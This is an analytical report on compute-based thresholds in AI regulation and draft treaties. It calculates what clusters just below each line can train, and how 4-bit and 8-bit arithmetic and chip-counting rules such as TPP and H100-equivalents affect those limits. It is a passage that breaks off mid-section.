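# How software weakens hardware thresholds for AI oversight, and how to redefine them

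## What hardware thresholds count and what they assume

A hardware threshold is a number above which a rule about artificial intelligence applies. The rule may require a company to register its chips, report a training run, ask for a licence or stop. Lawmakers and treaty drafters have defined these thresholds by the amount of arithmetic used to train one model, the speed of a group of chips, or the specifications of a single chip. The European Union and California apply thresholds to training, the United States applies one to chip exports, and several draft treaties would set much lower ones. All of them depend on assumptions about how people train large models, and new software keeps changing how that is done. Developers can now compute with numbers stored in fewer bits, keep part of a model outside a chip's fast memory, train over ordinary internet links, and pool graphics cards meant for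 games. Each technique changes what people can do with hardware below a threshold.

### How developers train a large model

A language model is a list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions that uses them to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. To train the model, the developer runs a batch of text through it, measures how far its predictions miss, and calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error. Together, these changes are called the gradient. An algorithm called the optimiser then uses the gradient to adjust all the parameters slightly, and the developer repeats the cycle with new text hundreds of thousands of times.

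Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum. A standard rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of training text, with two for the model's prediction and four for computing the gradient. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which corresponds to about 16 trillion tokens by this rule. One NVIDIA H100, the data-centre chip that most proposals use as their reference, performs at best 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 1,200 years to train the model.

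So developers split the work among thousands of accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. They usually use data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own share of the text. After every step the replicas average their gradients, which keeps the copies identical. The gradient has one entry per parameter, so for Llama 3.1-405B at 16 bits it is 810 gigabytes. A link of 400 gigabits per second, the low end of what Rahman describes as standard in modern data centres, carries that in 16 seconds, and a real cluster uses many such links at once. A household connection of 100 megabits per second would take 18 hours for a single step.

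Memory also constrains the layout. An accelerator works at full speed only on data in its accelerator memory, which is fast memory (usually high-bandwidth memory, HBM) mounted next to the processor. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. At 16 bits, the parameters of Llama 3.1-405B alone take up eleven H100s. Training also needs room for the gradient and for the running averages that the optimiser keeps, which makes the requirement several times larger. When a replica does not fit on one chip, the developer splits it across several, and those chips must pass intermediate results back and forth within every step. Rahman gives two other reasons for keeping the chips together: staff can maintain all the hardware at one site, and shared memory makes a chip failure less disruptive.

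### Why overseers count hardware

Overseers would like to limit what a model can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would have preferred such a limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They chose to limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training. A developer does know in advance roughly how many operations a run will take, since it has to buy or rent the chips.

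The chips also come from few places. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could in principle count every new accelerator. Large clusters are also conspicuous because they use so much power. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock.

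Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a rule that starts there hardly affects private individuals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets a much higher threshold and limits oversight to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. The aim is to cover frontier development and mass deployment without intruding on smaller activities. I see this as the central bargain of hardware thresholds, though it holds only while dangerous work needs large amounts of hardware.

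Software can undermine that condition. If it lets a harmful project run on no more hardware than a hobbyist uses, an overseer must either miss the project or start inspecting ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such inspections are feasible and call them undesirable in any case.

### Training runs, clusters and chips

FLOP measures the size of a training run in operations, while FLOP/s measures the speed of hardware in operations per second. Multiplying FLOP/s by the seconds of use gives the total FLOP.

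A training-run threshold limits or flags the total operations used to train one model. The best-known example is in the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the act presumes a general-purpose model to have systemic risk, meaning capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, a duty that has applied since August 2025. As the law firm Freshfields points out, the Commission can revise the threshold by delegated act, without a new statute. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, but it comes from Commission guidelines that do not bind the courts.

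California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. Neither state caps the size of training runs, but SB 53 requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23, and would monitor every run above 10^22. Some models that existed when they wrote had already exceeded the threshold for the training ban, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they estimate at 3 × 10^24. Koopmanschap and Barten compare this draft with three others from 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban runs above 10^25. *Keep the Future Human*, by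 Anthony Aguirre, and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would both require licences from 10^25 and ban runs only above 10^27. All four drafts would ban the largest runs, but their thresholds for a ban differ by up to a factor of a thousand.

A regulator can't determine a training run's FLOP count from outside the building, so one with only a training-run threshold mostly depends on the developer's word. A cluster threshold attaches duties to the hardware instead. Scher and colleagues explain that the two are linked because a cap on the speed of unmonitored hardware makes a prohibited run on it too slow to be practical.

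The United States had such a threshold for fifteen months. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by links of over 100 gigabits per second, and together had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The connections could be indirect, so if machine A was linked to B and B to C, all three belonged to the cluster.

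In September 2024 the department proposed its own version (Federal Register, 2024), with small changes in wording that matter to drafters. It raised the link speed to 300 gigabits per second, which would exempt clusters with slower networks. It also dropped the single-data-centre condition, which would bring in neighbouring buildings joined by fast fibre. Speed would be counted without sparsity, a mode in which a chip skips zeros and for which makers often advertise a doubled rate. A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of multiplying and adding, would count as two operations. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds. The rule was still a proposal when the order lost its force in January 2025.

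To compare these thresholds with the treaty proposals, the table converts each cluster threshold to H100-equivalents by dividing its computing speed by that of one H100, which is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The last column multiplies the result by the $25,000 per chip that Rahman assumes, and leaves out servers, networking and buildings.

| Threshold | Status | Duty above the line | Line as written | H100-equivalents | Price of the chips |
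|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Ended January 2025 | Report | 10^20 operations/s, one data centre, links over 100 Gbit/s | 101,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Commerce Department rule (2024) | Proposal only | Report each quarter | Over 10^20 operations/s, links over 300 Gbit/s | 101,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Aguirre (2025), upper line | Proposal | Prohibited | 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 | $2.5 billion |
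| Miotti and colleagues (2025), upper line | Proposal | Prohibited | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,100 | $250 million |
| Aguirre (2025), lower line | Proposal | Licence | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,010 | $25 million |
| Miotti and colleagues (2025), lower line | Proposal | Licence | 10^17 FLOP/s | 101 | $2.5 million |
| Draft treaty with a 16-chip line (2025) | Proposal | Monitoring in a declared facility | Over 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB; same site, links over 25 Gbit/s, or joint workloads | 16 | $0.4 million |

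The highest threshold is about 6,300 times the lowest. The figures for the two American texts also depend on the number format, which neither text specifies. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so if 8-bit operations count, about 50,500 H100s are enough to reach 10^20 operations per second.

A chip threshold applies to each product individually, before it is connected to others, and the duty to comply usually falls on the exporter. American export controls rely on total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. The formula is TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the chip's speed in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second without sparsity, and the 2 is there because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations by convention. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates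 per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the score barely changes. The October 2023 controls set their main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's, and the Commerce Department has since revised the rules.

In the draft treaty, the figure 15,824 is both the TPP of one H100 (989 × 16 bits) and, by coincidence, the combined speed of sixteen H100s in trillions of FLOP/s (989 × 16 chips), so the two are easy to confuse.

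### Four assumptions behind the numbers

Any threshold set in FLOP assumes that an operation has a fixed value. Executive Order 14110 counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a bit length, so a 4-bit multiplication counted the same as a 32-bit one. Scher and colleagues count either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its count by switching format. The value of an operation also changes over time, and Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after two years a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP allows a level of capability that would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. This is a large part of why their treaty restricts research as well as hardware.

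Most cluster thresholds mention speed and leave out memory. Scher and colleagues argue that memory and other chip properties matter less than operations per second. A speed limit does indirectly limit model size if a small cluster has little memory and the model must fit into it, but the amount of memory that comes with a given speed varies widely. Rahman lists sets of chips that all fall at or just under 16 H100-equivalents: 17 of Google's TPU v6e chips have 544 gigabytes in total, 16 H100s have 1,280, and 50 of NVIDIA's older A100s have 4,000. The draft treaty also caps memory, but only accelerator memory. This assumes that the data must sit there rather than in the slower, cheaper host memory of the computer around the chips.

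The link speeds in the table, from 25 to 300 gigabits per second, are based on the belief that training needs fast connections in one place. Scher and colleagues picked 25 because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that. The belief was sensible if replicas must exchange a full gradient after every step, because each step would then take 18 hours over a household line, as calculated above. Scher and colleagues' draft also covers chips "networked to perform workloads together" at any speed. That wording would legally cover a scattered cluster, but whether it applies depends on what the owners do with the chips, which an inspector cannot see by looking at a cable.

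Almost all of these thresholds leave out consumer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their analysis to AI accelerators and leave consumer graphics cards to later research. Scher and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary between AI chips and others, and their definition includes repurposed hardware, but they set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents partly so that nobody crosses it by accident with a few old games consoles. Leaving out any single household is clearly right, but these exclusions also assume that the machines in millions of households cannot add up to anything an overseer should worry about. The American order's definition would have excluded home computers however many were joined together, because they are not in a single data centre.

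## Step one: work out what a cluster just below the threshold can do

A cluster threshold leaves the owner of a slightly smaller cluster alone, so a drafter needs to know how much training that owner could do. The baseline calculation is a single division:

time = operations / (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that training achieves in practice. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data or recover from failures.

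Scher and colleagues do this calculation for 16 H100s, a cluster that their draft treaty would leave unmonitored. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast as 16-bit, so the cluster completes about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that speed it would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty starts to monitor training runs, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the treaty prohibits them. They conclude that reaching the monitoring threshold on undeclared chips is feasible, but that reaching the prohibition threshold would be "somewhat impractical".

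The same cluster passes the treaty's 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of existing models in 73 days. Many strong models are already public, and Scher and colleagues rely on this limit to stop people from modifying them heavily. They count between 50 and 100 models, public or not, trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The cluster threshold does little to stop a patient owner of 16 chips from exceeding the limit.

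The 50% figure is an assumption that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. There is little public evidence on utilisation. When Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed the growth of training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. At 30% utilisation, the two-year run would take 3.3 years.

The same division shows whether a proposal's cluster threshold and training-run threshold are consistent. The table applies it to rules from the previous section, at 50% utilisation. It also includes the American order's duty to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, which Rahman describes. The treaty rows use 8-bit arithmetic, and the other rows use the speed as written.

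| Rule | Cluster line | Training-run line | Time for a cluster at the line to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, reporting | 10^20 operations/s | 10^26 | 23 days |
| Aguirre, licence | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^25 | 7.6 months |
| Aguirre, prohibition | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^27 | 7.6 months |
| Miotti and colleagues, licence | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^25 | 6.3 years |
| Miotti and colleagues, prohibition | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^27 | 6.3 years |
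| Draft treaty, further training | 16 H100-equivalents | 10^23 | 73 days |
| Draft treaty, prohibition | 16 H100-equivalents | 10^24 | 2 years |

The American cluster threshold did almost nothing to back up the duty to report large runs, since a company with a cluster just below it could finish a reportable run in about three weeks. Miotti and colleagues' thresholds are far more cautious. They allow unlicensed clusters about six times as fast as the treaty's, but their training limits are also much higher.

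### How long a run can sensibly last

Whether two years, or 7.6 months, is a real obstacle depends on how long a developer would be willing to train. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a choice of starting date. A developer with a fixed budget and a deadline can buy chips now and use them for a long time, or wait, buy better chips and use them for less time. If the performance that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, the operations completed by the deadline are proportional to e^(g × start date) × (deadline − start date). That product is largest when training starts 1/g before the deadline.

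Better algorithms and growing budgets are further reasons to wait, so their rates add to the hardware rate:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

T is the longest sensible run in years, and g_H, g_S and g_I are the growth rates of hardware price-performance, software efficiency and spending (the I stands for investment). Each rate goes in as the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Software that improves threefold a year enters as ln 3 = 1.10. Rahman applies the formula to recent trends and to a world in which the draft treaty has slowed progress:

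| Input | Recent growth per year | Logarithm | Assumed growth under the treaty | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware (g_H) | 1.37× | 0.315 | 1.06× | 0.058 |
| Software (g_S) | 3× | 1.099 | 1.5× | 0.405 |
| Spending (g_I) | 3.5× | 1.253 | 1.03× | 0.030 |
| Sum | | 2.67 | | 0.493 |
| Longest run (T) | | 4.5 months | | 740 days |

Entering the treaty's percentages directly, as 0.06, 0.50 and 0.03, would give 619 days, an error of four months.

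The recent growth rates are estimates of observed trends. The treaty rates are assumptions that Rahman chose after corresponding with the treaty's authors. The treaty aims to stop progress in algorithms and hardware completely, but Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic. Software supplies about four-fifths of the sum, so the result depends mostly on how well the research ban works. If software efficiency still doubled every year, the longest run would be 467 days, and 16 H100s would reach 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If it grew by 25% a year, the longest run would be 3.2 years, and the same chips would reach 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Whether a single unmonitored cluster can pass the treaty's main limit therefore depends on how fast software would improve under the ban, which nobody has measured.

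The estimate for current conditions is also open to dispute. Epoch AI leaves out spending growth, arguing that a developer can add newly bought chips during a run and so need not wait for a larger budget. That raises the longest sensible run to 8.6 months, with a confidence interval from 6.1 to 14.2. A cluster just below Aguirre's licensing line could reach 10^25 FLOP in 8.6 months, but not in Rahman's 4.5. Under the treaty, it hardly matters whether spending growth is counted, because spending barely grows.

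The formula describes a developer who wants the most computation per dollar by a deadline, so it doesn't constrain a government or a small group that wants one particular model and is willing to wait. But Rahman points out that whistleblowers and inspections have more chances to expose a longer run, which pushes evaders towards shorter ones. I would test a threshold against runs of both 4.5 months and 740 days and treat neither as an upper limit.

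A treaty that slows research also makes long runs more attractive. Sixteen H100s complete about 1.9 × 10^23 operations in 4.5 months and 1.0 × 10^24 in 740 days. A successful research ban would thus make it worthwhile to run about five times as many operations on the same unmonitored chips.

### How large a model fits

Speed determines how many operations a cluster can perform, and memory determines how large a model those operations can train. Rahman fits a model of 91 billion parameters into the 1,280 gigabytes of 16 H100s, or about 14 bytes per parameter. Storing a parameter at 16 bits takes only two bytes. Most of the other twelve typically hold the optimiser's running averages and a more precise copy of the parameter.

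The Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, gives a rough idea of how much training suits a model of that size. For a fixed budget of operations, a developer gets the best model by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. The six-operations rule from the previous section can be written C = 6ND, where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With D = 20N, this becomes C = 120N². For 91 billion parameters, C is 120 × (9.1 × 10^10)², or about 10^24 FLOP. This figure is this report's own estimate from two rules of thumb, but it fits Rahman's simulator, in which a model of this size is only slightly overtrained at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

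Overtraining means spending more operations on a small model than would be best if a larger one could be trained. Sixteen H100s happen to be well balanced, since two years of work is about what their memory can use efficiently. Other clusters of the same speed are not:

- Seventeen of Google's TPU v6e chips have 544 gigabytes, enough for about 39 billion parameters, and the balance point is 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A two-year run in 8-bit arithmetic would overtrain the model more than fivefold.
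- Fifty A100s have 4,000 gigabytes, and Rahman puts a model of 250 billion parameters on them, with a balance point of 7.5 × 10^24. But A100s lack the 8-bit floating-point format, so they would need about 30 years to get there.

The A100s' extra memory is therefore of little use to a cluster working alone. It becomes useful when several clusters share a run, because together they can supply the operations that one cluster lacks.

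Too little memory makes training less efficient but doesn't stop it. Rahman expresses the loss as a discount on operations, so that a model overtrained 1.3 times is as good as a balanced one trained with 98% of the operations. The figure falls to 63% at seven times and 21% at 51 times. Developers also overtrain deliberately, since a smaller model costs less to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts frontier models at up to 100 times overtrained by the Chinchilla standard. A drafter who treats the balance point as a maximum will underestimate what a small cluster can produce.

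### Why a fixed line loosens

These calculations count operations, but the same number of operations produces a more capable model as algorithms and training data improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold gain per year, which is still a common central estimate but an uncertain one. The newer *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two to six times a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a gain of 6 times a year from algorithmic progress. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one capability score per model, then estimates how much that score rises with training compute when the training method stays the same. It attributes any further rise over time to algorithmic progress. The estimate of the effect of compute is the weak point, because it rests on three families of Meta's Llama models. One family implies a gain of 4 times a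 year and another 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

Scher and colleagues conclude that the cluster threshold must shrink by the same factor each year to hold the permitted capability steady. If that factor is three, a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents falls to 1.8 after two years. If it is six, the threshold falls to less than half a chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a larger example, a job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 but only about 1,000 in 2024. Cheaper chips don't change what a threshold set in H100-equivalents permits, but they let more people afford a cluster just below it.

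Small clusters may benefit less than these figures suggest, because many innovations save little compute in small training runs and much more in large ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 88% of its estimated gains between 2017 and 2023 to two such innovations: the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the Chinchilla rule.

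Patel and Han trained small models with the published recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP per model, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the operations needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut them 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below threefold a year, but their largest runs were a hundred thousand times smaller than the treaty's 10^24 FLOP limit, and they used no company's private methods.

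Progress at the frontier has sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed how well 13 of OpenAI's base models predict a fixed set of its own code. The error measure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs could account for some of this, so the result doesn't give a yearly rate for a fixed cluster, but it suggests that rates measured before 2026 are a poor guide to the next few years. A drafter could reasonably start with a threefold rate of improvement a year and use sixfold as a stress test. Even at the 1.5-fold rate that Rahman assumes under the treaty, 16 chips would do the work of 36 after two years.

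### Why sixteen chips

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents as a compromise. The threshold has to be low enough that a single unmonitored cluster can't reach 10^24 FLOP in a realistic time. They consider the smaller runs that 16 chips can finish in that time acceptable, at least with the algorithms of 2025. A higher threshold would burden ordinary owners less and be easier to enforce, because small clusters are hard to find. They think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen is already well below the size they are confident of finding, and they picked it partly because lower numbers would be even harder to enforce.

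They accept that the threshold may have to drop to eight. That would double the times, so 10^24 FLOP would take four years and the 10^23 limit about five months. It would also halve the memory to 640 gigabytes, and the largest model that fits would shrink to about 46 billion parameters. Balanced compute grows with the square of model size, so it would fall to a quarter, about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Lowering the threshold would burden owners and inspectors. Eight H100s fill one standard server, so a threshold below eight would cover single machines that universities and small companies use for ordinary research. Scher and colleagues expect that some small owners would have to move their chips to a larger, declared data centre and use them remotely. They don't consider this onerous, since cloud customers already work that way, but each reduction would add more owners who have to move their chips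 and more sites for inspectors to find.

They call the threshold of 16 plausibly sufficient only in combination with the treaty's ban on research into better algorithms. If a national regulator copied the number without the ban, its threshold would weaken as fast as algorithms improved, and it would need to revise the number about as often as the models improve.

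## Step two: test the threshold against lower numerical precision

In step one, 16 H100s reached 10^24 FLOP in two years, which already includes the speedup from the 8-bit arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, can also compute with 4-bit numbers, and in 2026 NVIDIA published large production models trained in 4-bit. A drafter has to work out how much this speeds up a cluster below the threshold, and whether the law counts a 4-bit operation as a full one.

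### How few bits can hold a number

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, several give an exponent that sets the scale, and the rest give the digits. FP32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 digit bits. Most of the experiments below use BF16, a 16-bit format, as their reference. It also has 8 exponent bits but only 7 digit bits, so it covers the same range in much coarser steps. FP8 has two or three digit bits. The usual FP4 format has one and can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with either sign.

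Those few values are useful for a model's parameters only if the chip also stores a scale. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, splits the numbers into blocks of 16 and gives each block an 8-bit scale. If the largest number in a block is 0.012, the scale is 0.002 and the chip stores that number as 6. Dividing 0.0075 by the scale gives 3.75, which rounds to 4 and converts back to 0.008. Dividing 0.0004 gives 0.2, which rounds to zero. The scale adds half a bit per number, so each number takes 4.5 bits in NVFP4.

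### Rounding during training and after it

Quantizing a trained model means rounding its parameters once so that it needs less memory and runs faster. If the result is poor, the developer still has the original. Training in low precision is harder because the chip rounds at every step and each step builds on the last, so small errors can accumulate.

Developers therefore mix formats. In NVIDIA's method, the chip rounds the inputs of the large matrix multiplications to 4 bits, multiplies them, and adds up the products in 32 bits. The developer keeps the gradient, the optimiser's running averages and a master copy of every parameter in FP32. At each step the optimiser adjusts the master copy, and the chip makes a new 4-bit copy from it.

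The master copy needs the extra bits because each adjustment is tiny. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.008 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a parameter of 1 changes nothing. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a related problem that NVIDIA had when training the model. To speed up communication, the team began accumulating the gradient of the output layer in BF16, and training became unstable after about 8 trillion tokens. It recovered when they returned to an earlier saved version and restored FP32.

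The main gain from 4-bit training is speed. It saves little memory because the master copy and running averages stay at 32 bits. Training needed about 14 bytes per parameter in step one. Shrinking the 2-byte working copy to about half a byte reduces that to 12.6, so the largest model that fits in 1,280 gigabytes grows only from 91 to about 102 billion parameters.

### How much quality low-precision training costs

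The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic in 2024. It reported that in its tests the loss (the model's prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit figure. Developers have since widely adopted 8-bit training.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) compares 4-bit and 8-bit training of a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly over 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did better on some mathematics and multilingual tests and worse on coding, where it averaged 56.7% against 59.5%. NVIDIA suspects that the coding gap is noise.

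The method needed several safeguards. NVIDIA kept about 15% of the layers in 16 bits, mostly at the end of the network, and scrambled some of the inputs so that a single extreme value wouldn't distort the rest of its block. It also rounded gradients at random, with 2.3 becoming 3 in 30% of cases and 2 in the rest, so the errors averaged out. Removing any one of these safeguards made the loss worse.

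NVIDIA then used the method for production models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), published in April, describes a model with 120 billion parameters, and Nemotron 3 Ultra followed in June with 550 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models that use about a tenth of their parameters for each token, so their operation counts depend on the parameters used, not the total. The operation counts in the table are estimates from the six-operations rule.

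| Run | Arithmetic | Parameters (used per token) | Training tokens | Operations | Loss compared with higher precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 8-bit | 671 billion (37) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Within 0.25% of 16-bit in DeepSeek's tests |
| NVIDIA's 12-billion test (2025) | 4-bit | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Just over 1.5% above 8-bit |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | 4-bit | 120 billion (12) | 25 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | Improved in a late 8-bit trial, but task scores did not |
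| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 4-bit | 550 billion (55) | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 | Under 0.4% above 16-bit on average |

Both production runs exceeded the draft treaty's prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP, so 4-bit training already works at the scale the treaty is meant to stop.

The 0.4% for Ultra probably understates the difference between 4-bit and 16-bit training. NVIDIA had no complete 16-bit run to compare with, so it took saved versions of the model at three points, continued each in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens, and measured the difference. A model trained in 16 bits from the start might have had a larger advantage. Ultra also became unstable a second time, at around 16 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA never found the cause. Switching to 16 bits didn't help, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic wasn't the cause, but the team ended the run early, at 20 trillion tokens.

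Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) give the most careful comparison of recipes in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* They trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on up to a trillion tokens each. With their best recipe, the final loss was less than 1.2% higher than with 16-bit training for the smaller model and less than 0.81% higher for the larger one. When they put every layer of the smaller model into 4 bits, training failed after about 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short experiments can make a weak recipe look good. They think there is still no definitive solution.

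Most of this evidence comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips, and several of Agrusa's co-authors work there. The models are public, though, so anyone can test how well they perform.

The lost quality can be expressed in operations, the unit of the thresholds. Early studies of scaling found that loss is roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05. By that rule, a 0.4% higher loss is equivalent to training with 8% fewer operations, and a 1.5% higher loss to training with about 26% fewer. The conversion is crude, but it shows that a small increase in loss can cancel a good part of a speed-up.

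### Seven B200s below a 16-chip line

NVIDIA advertises 18,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the B200, a Blackwell chip, which includes the doubling from sparsity. Without sparsity, the figures are 9,000 at 4 bits, 4,500 at 8 bits and 2,250 at 16 bits. Multiplying any of these by its bit length gives a TPP (the export-control measure) of 36,000. Seven B200s therefore have a TPP of 252,000, just below the treaty's limit of 253,184, which is the TPP of 16 H100s.

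Seven chips may or may not exceed the treaty's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, because the treaty doesn't specify whether installed or usable memory counts. Each chip has 192 gigabytes installed, for a total of 1,344, but NVIDIA's eight-chip servers make only 180 per chip usable, for a total of 1,260.

If the threshold counts usable memory, the seven chips are not monitored. The next table shows what they could do in 740 days at 50% utilisation. Rahman calculates that 740 days is the longest sensible run under the treaty.

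| Arithmetic | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Operations in 740 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16-bit | 147 days | 4 years | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| All 8-bit | 73 days | 2 years | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 4-bit, with 15% of operations in 16-bit | 53 days | 17 months | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| 4-bit, with 15% of operations in 8-bit | 42 days | 14 months | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| All 4-bit | 37 days | 1 year | 2.0 × 10^24 |

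Going from 8 to 4 bits halves the time to the prohibition threshold only if every operation runs in 4 bits, and Agrusa and colleagues found that training then fails. With 15% of the work left at 16 bits, the cluster is about 1.4 times as fast as at 8 bits. If the loss gap is equivalent to losing 8% to 26% of the operations, as estimated above, the real gain is between nothing and 30%. With that 15% at 8 bits instead, the gain would be between 30% and 60%. NVIDIA's 2025 experiments measured accuracy, not training speed. Holding utilisation at 50% is also generous, since faster arithmetic leaves the chip waiting for data more often.

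Even so, a drafter should test with the full doubling, because the hardware is moving in that direction. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports that 4-bit arithmetic runs at four times the 16-bit speed on NVIDIA's GB200 systems, which use the same generation of chip as the B200, and at six times on the newer GB300. With 15% of the operations in 16-bit and the rest in 4-bit, the newer chip would be 1.7 times as fast as at 8 bits, or 2.3 times as fast if that 15% ran in 8-bit instead.

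The GB300 is also an exception to the rule that TPP is the same in every format. It runs six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, so its TPP is 1.5 times as high. If such a chip matched the B200 at 16 bits, seven of them would count as 15.9 H100-equivalents by their 16-bit speed and 23.9 by their 4-bit speed. The draft treaty's formula uses "the bit length of the multiply input" but doesn't specify which bit length, so the owner could choose the lower figure. Drafters can prevent this by using the highest TPP that a chip reaches in any format it supports. Only four such chips would then fit under the threshold, and they would need 14 months to reach 10^24 FLOP even if every operation ran in 4 bits, compared with eight months for seven.

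The H100 has no fast 4-bit mode, so it gains no speed from 4-bit precision. This makes the H100-equivalent a misleading unit for low-precision work, because when each chip uses its fastest format, a B200 does twice as many operations per H100-equivalent as an H100.

### Running a finished model

Low precision loosens a memory limit much more for running a model than for training one. Running a model doesn't require storing gradients or a master copy of the parameters, so the parameters themselves take up most of the memory. One trillion parameters need 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits, which exceeds the draft treaty's 1,280-gigabyte threshold, but only 500 gigabytes at 4 bits.

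The 500-gigabyte figure is a minimum. The block scales alone raise it to about 560, and developers usually leave the sensitive layers in more bits. For a smaller model, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) gives an average of 4.98 bits per parameter in a nominally 4-bit release, which takes 20.9 gigabytes, down from 61.5. The 4-bit version of Nemotron 3 Ultra takes about 330 gibibytes, or 5.2 bits per parameter. At those averages, a trillion-parameter model needs 620 to 645 gigabytes plus some room for the text it is working on, which is still only about half the limit.

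The loss of quality is small for large models:

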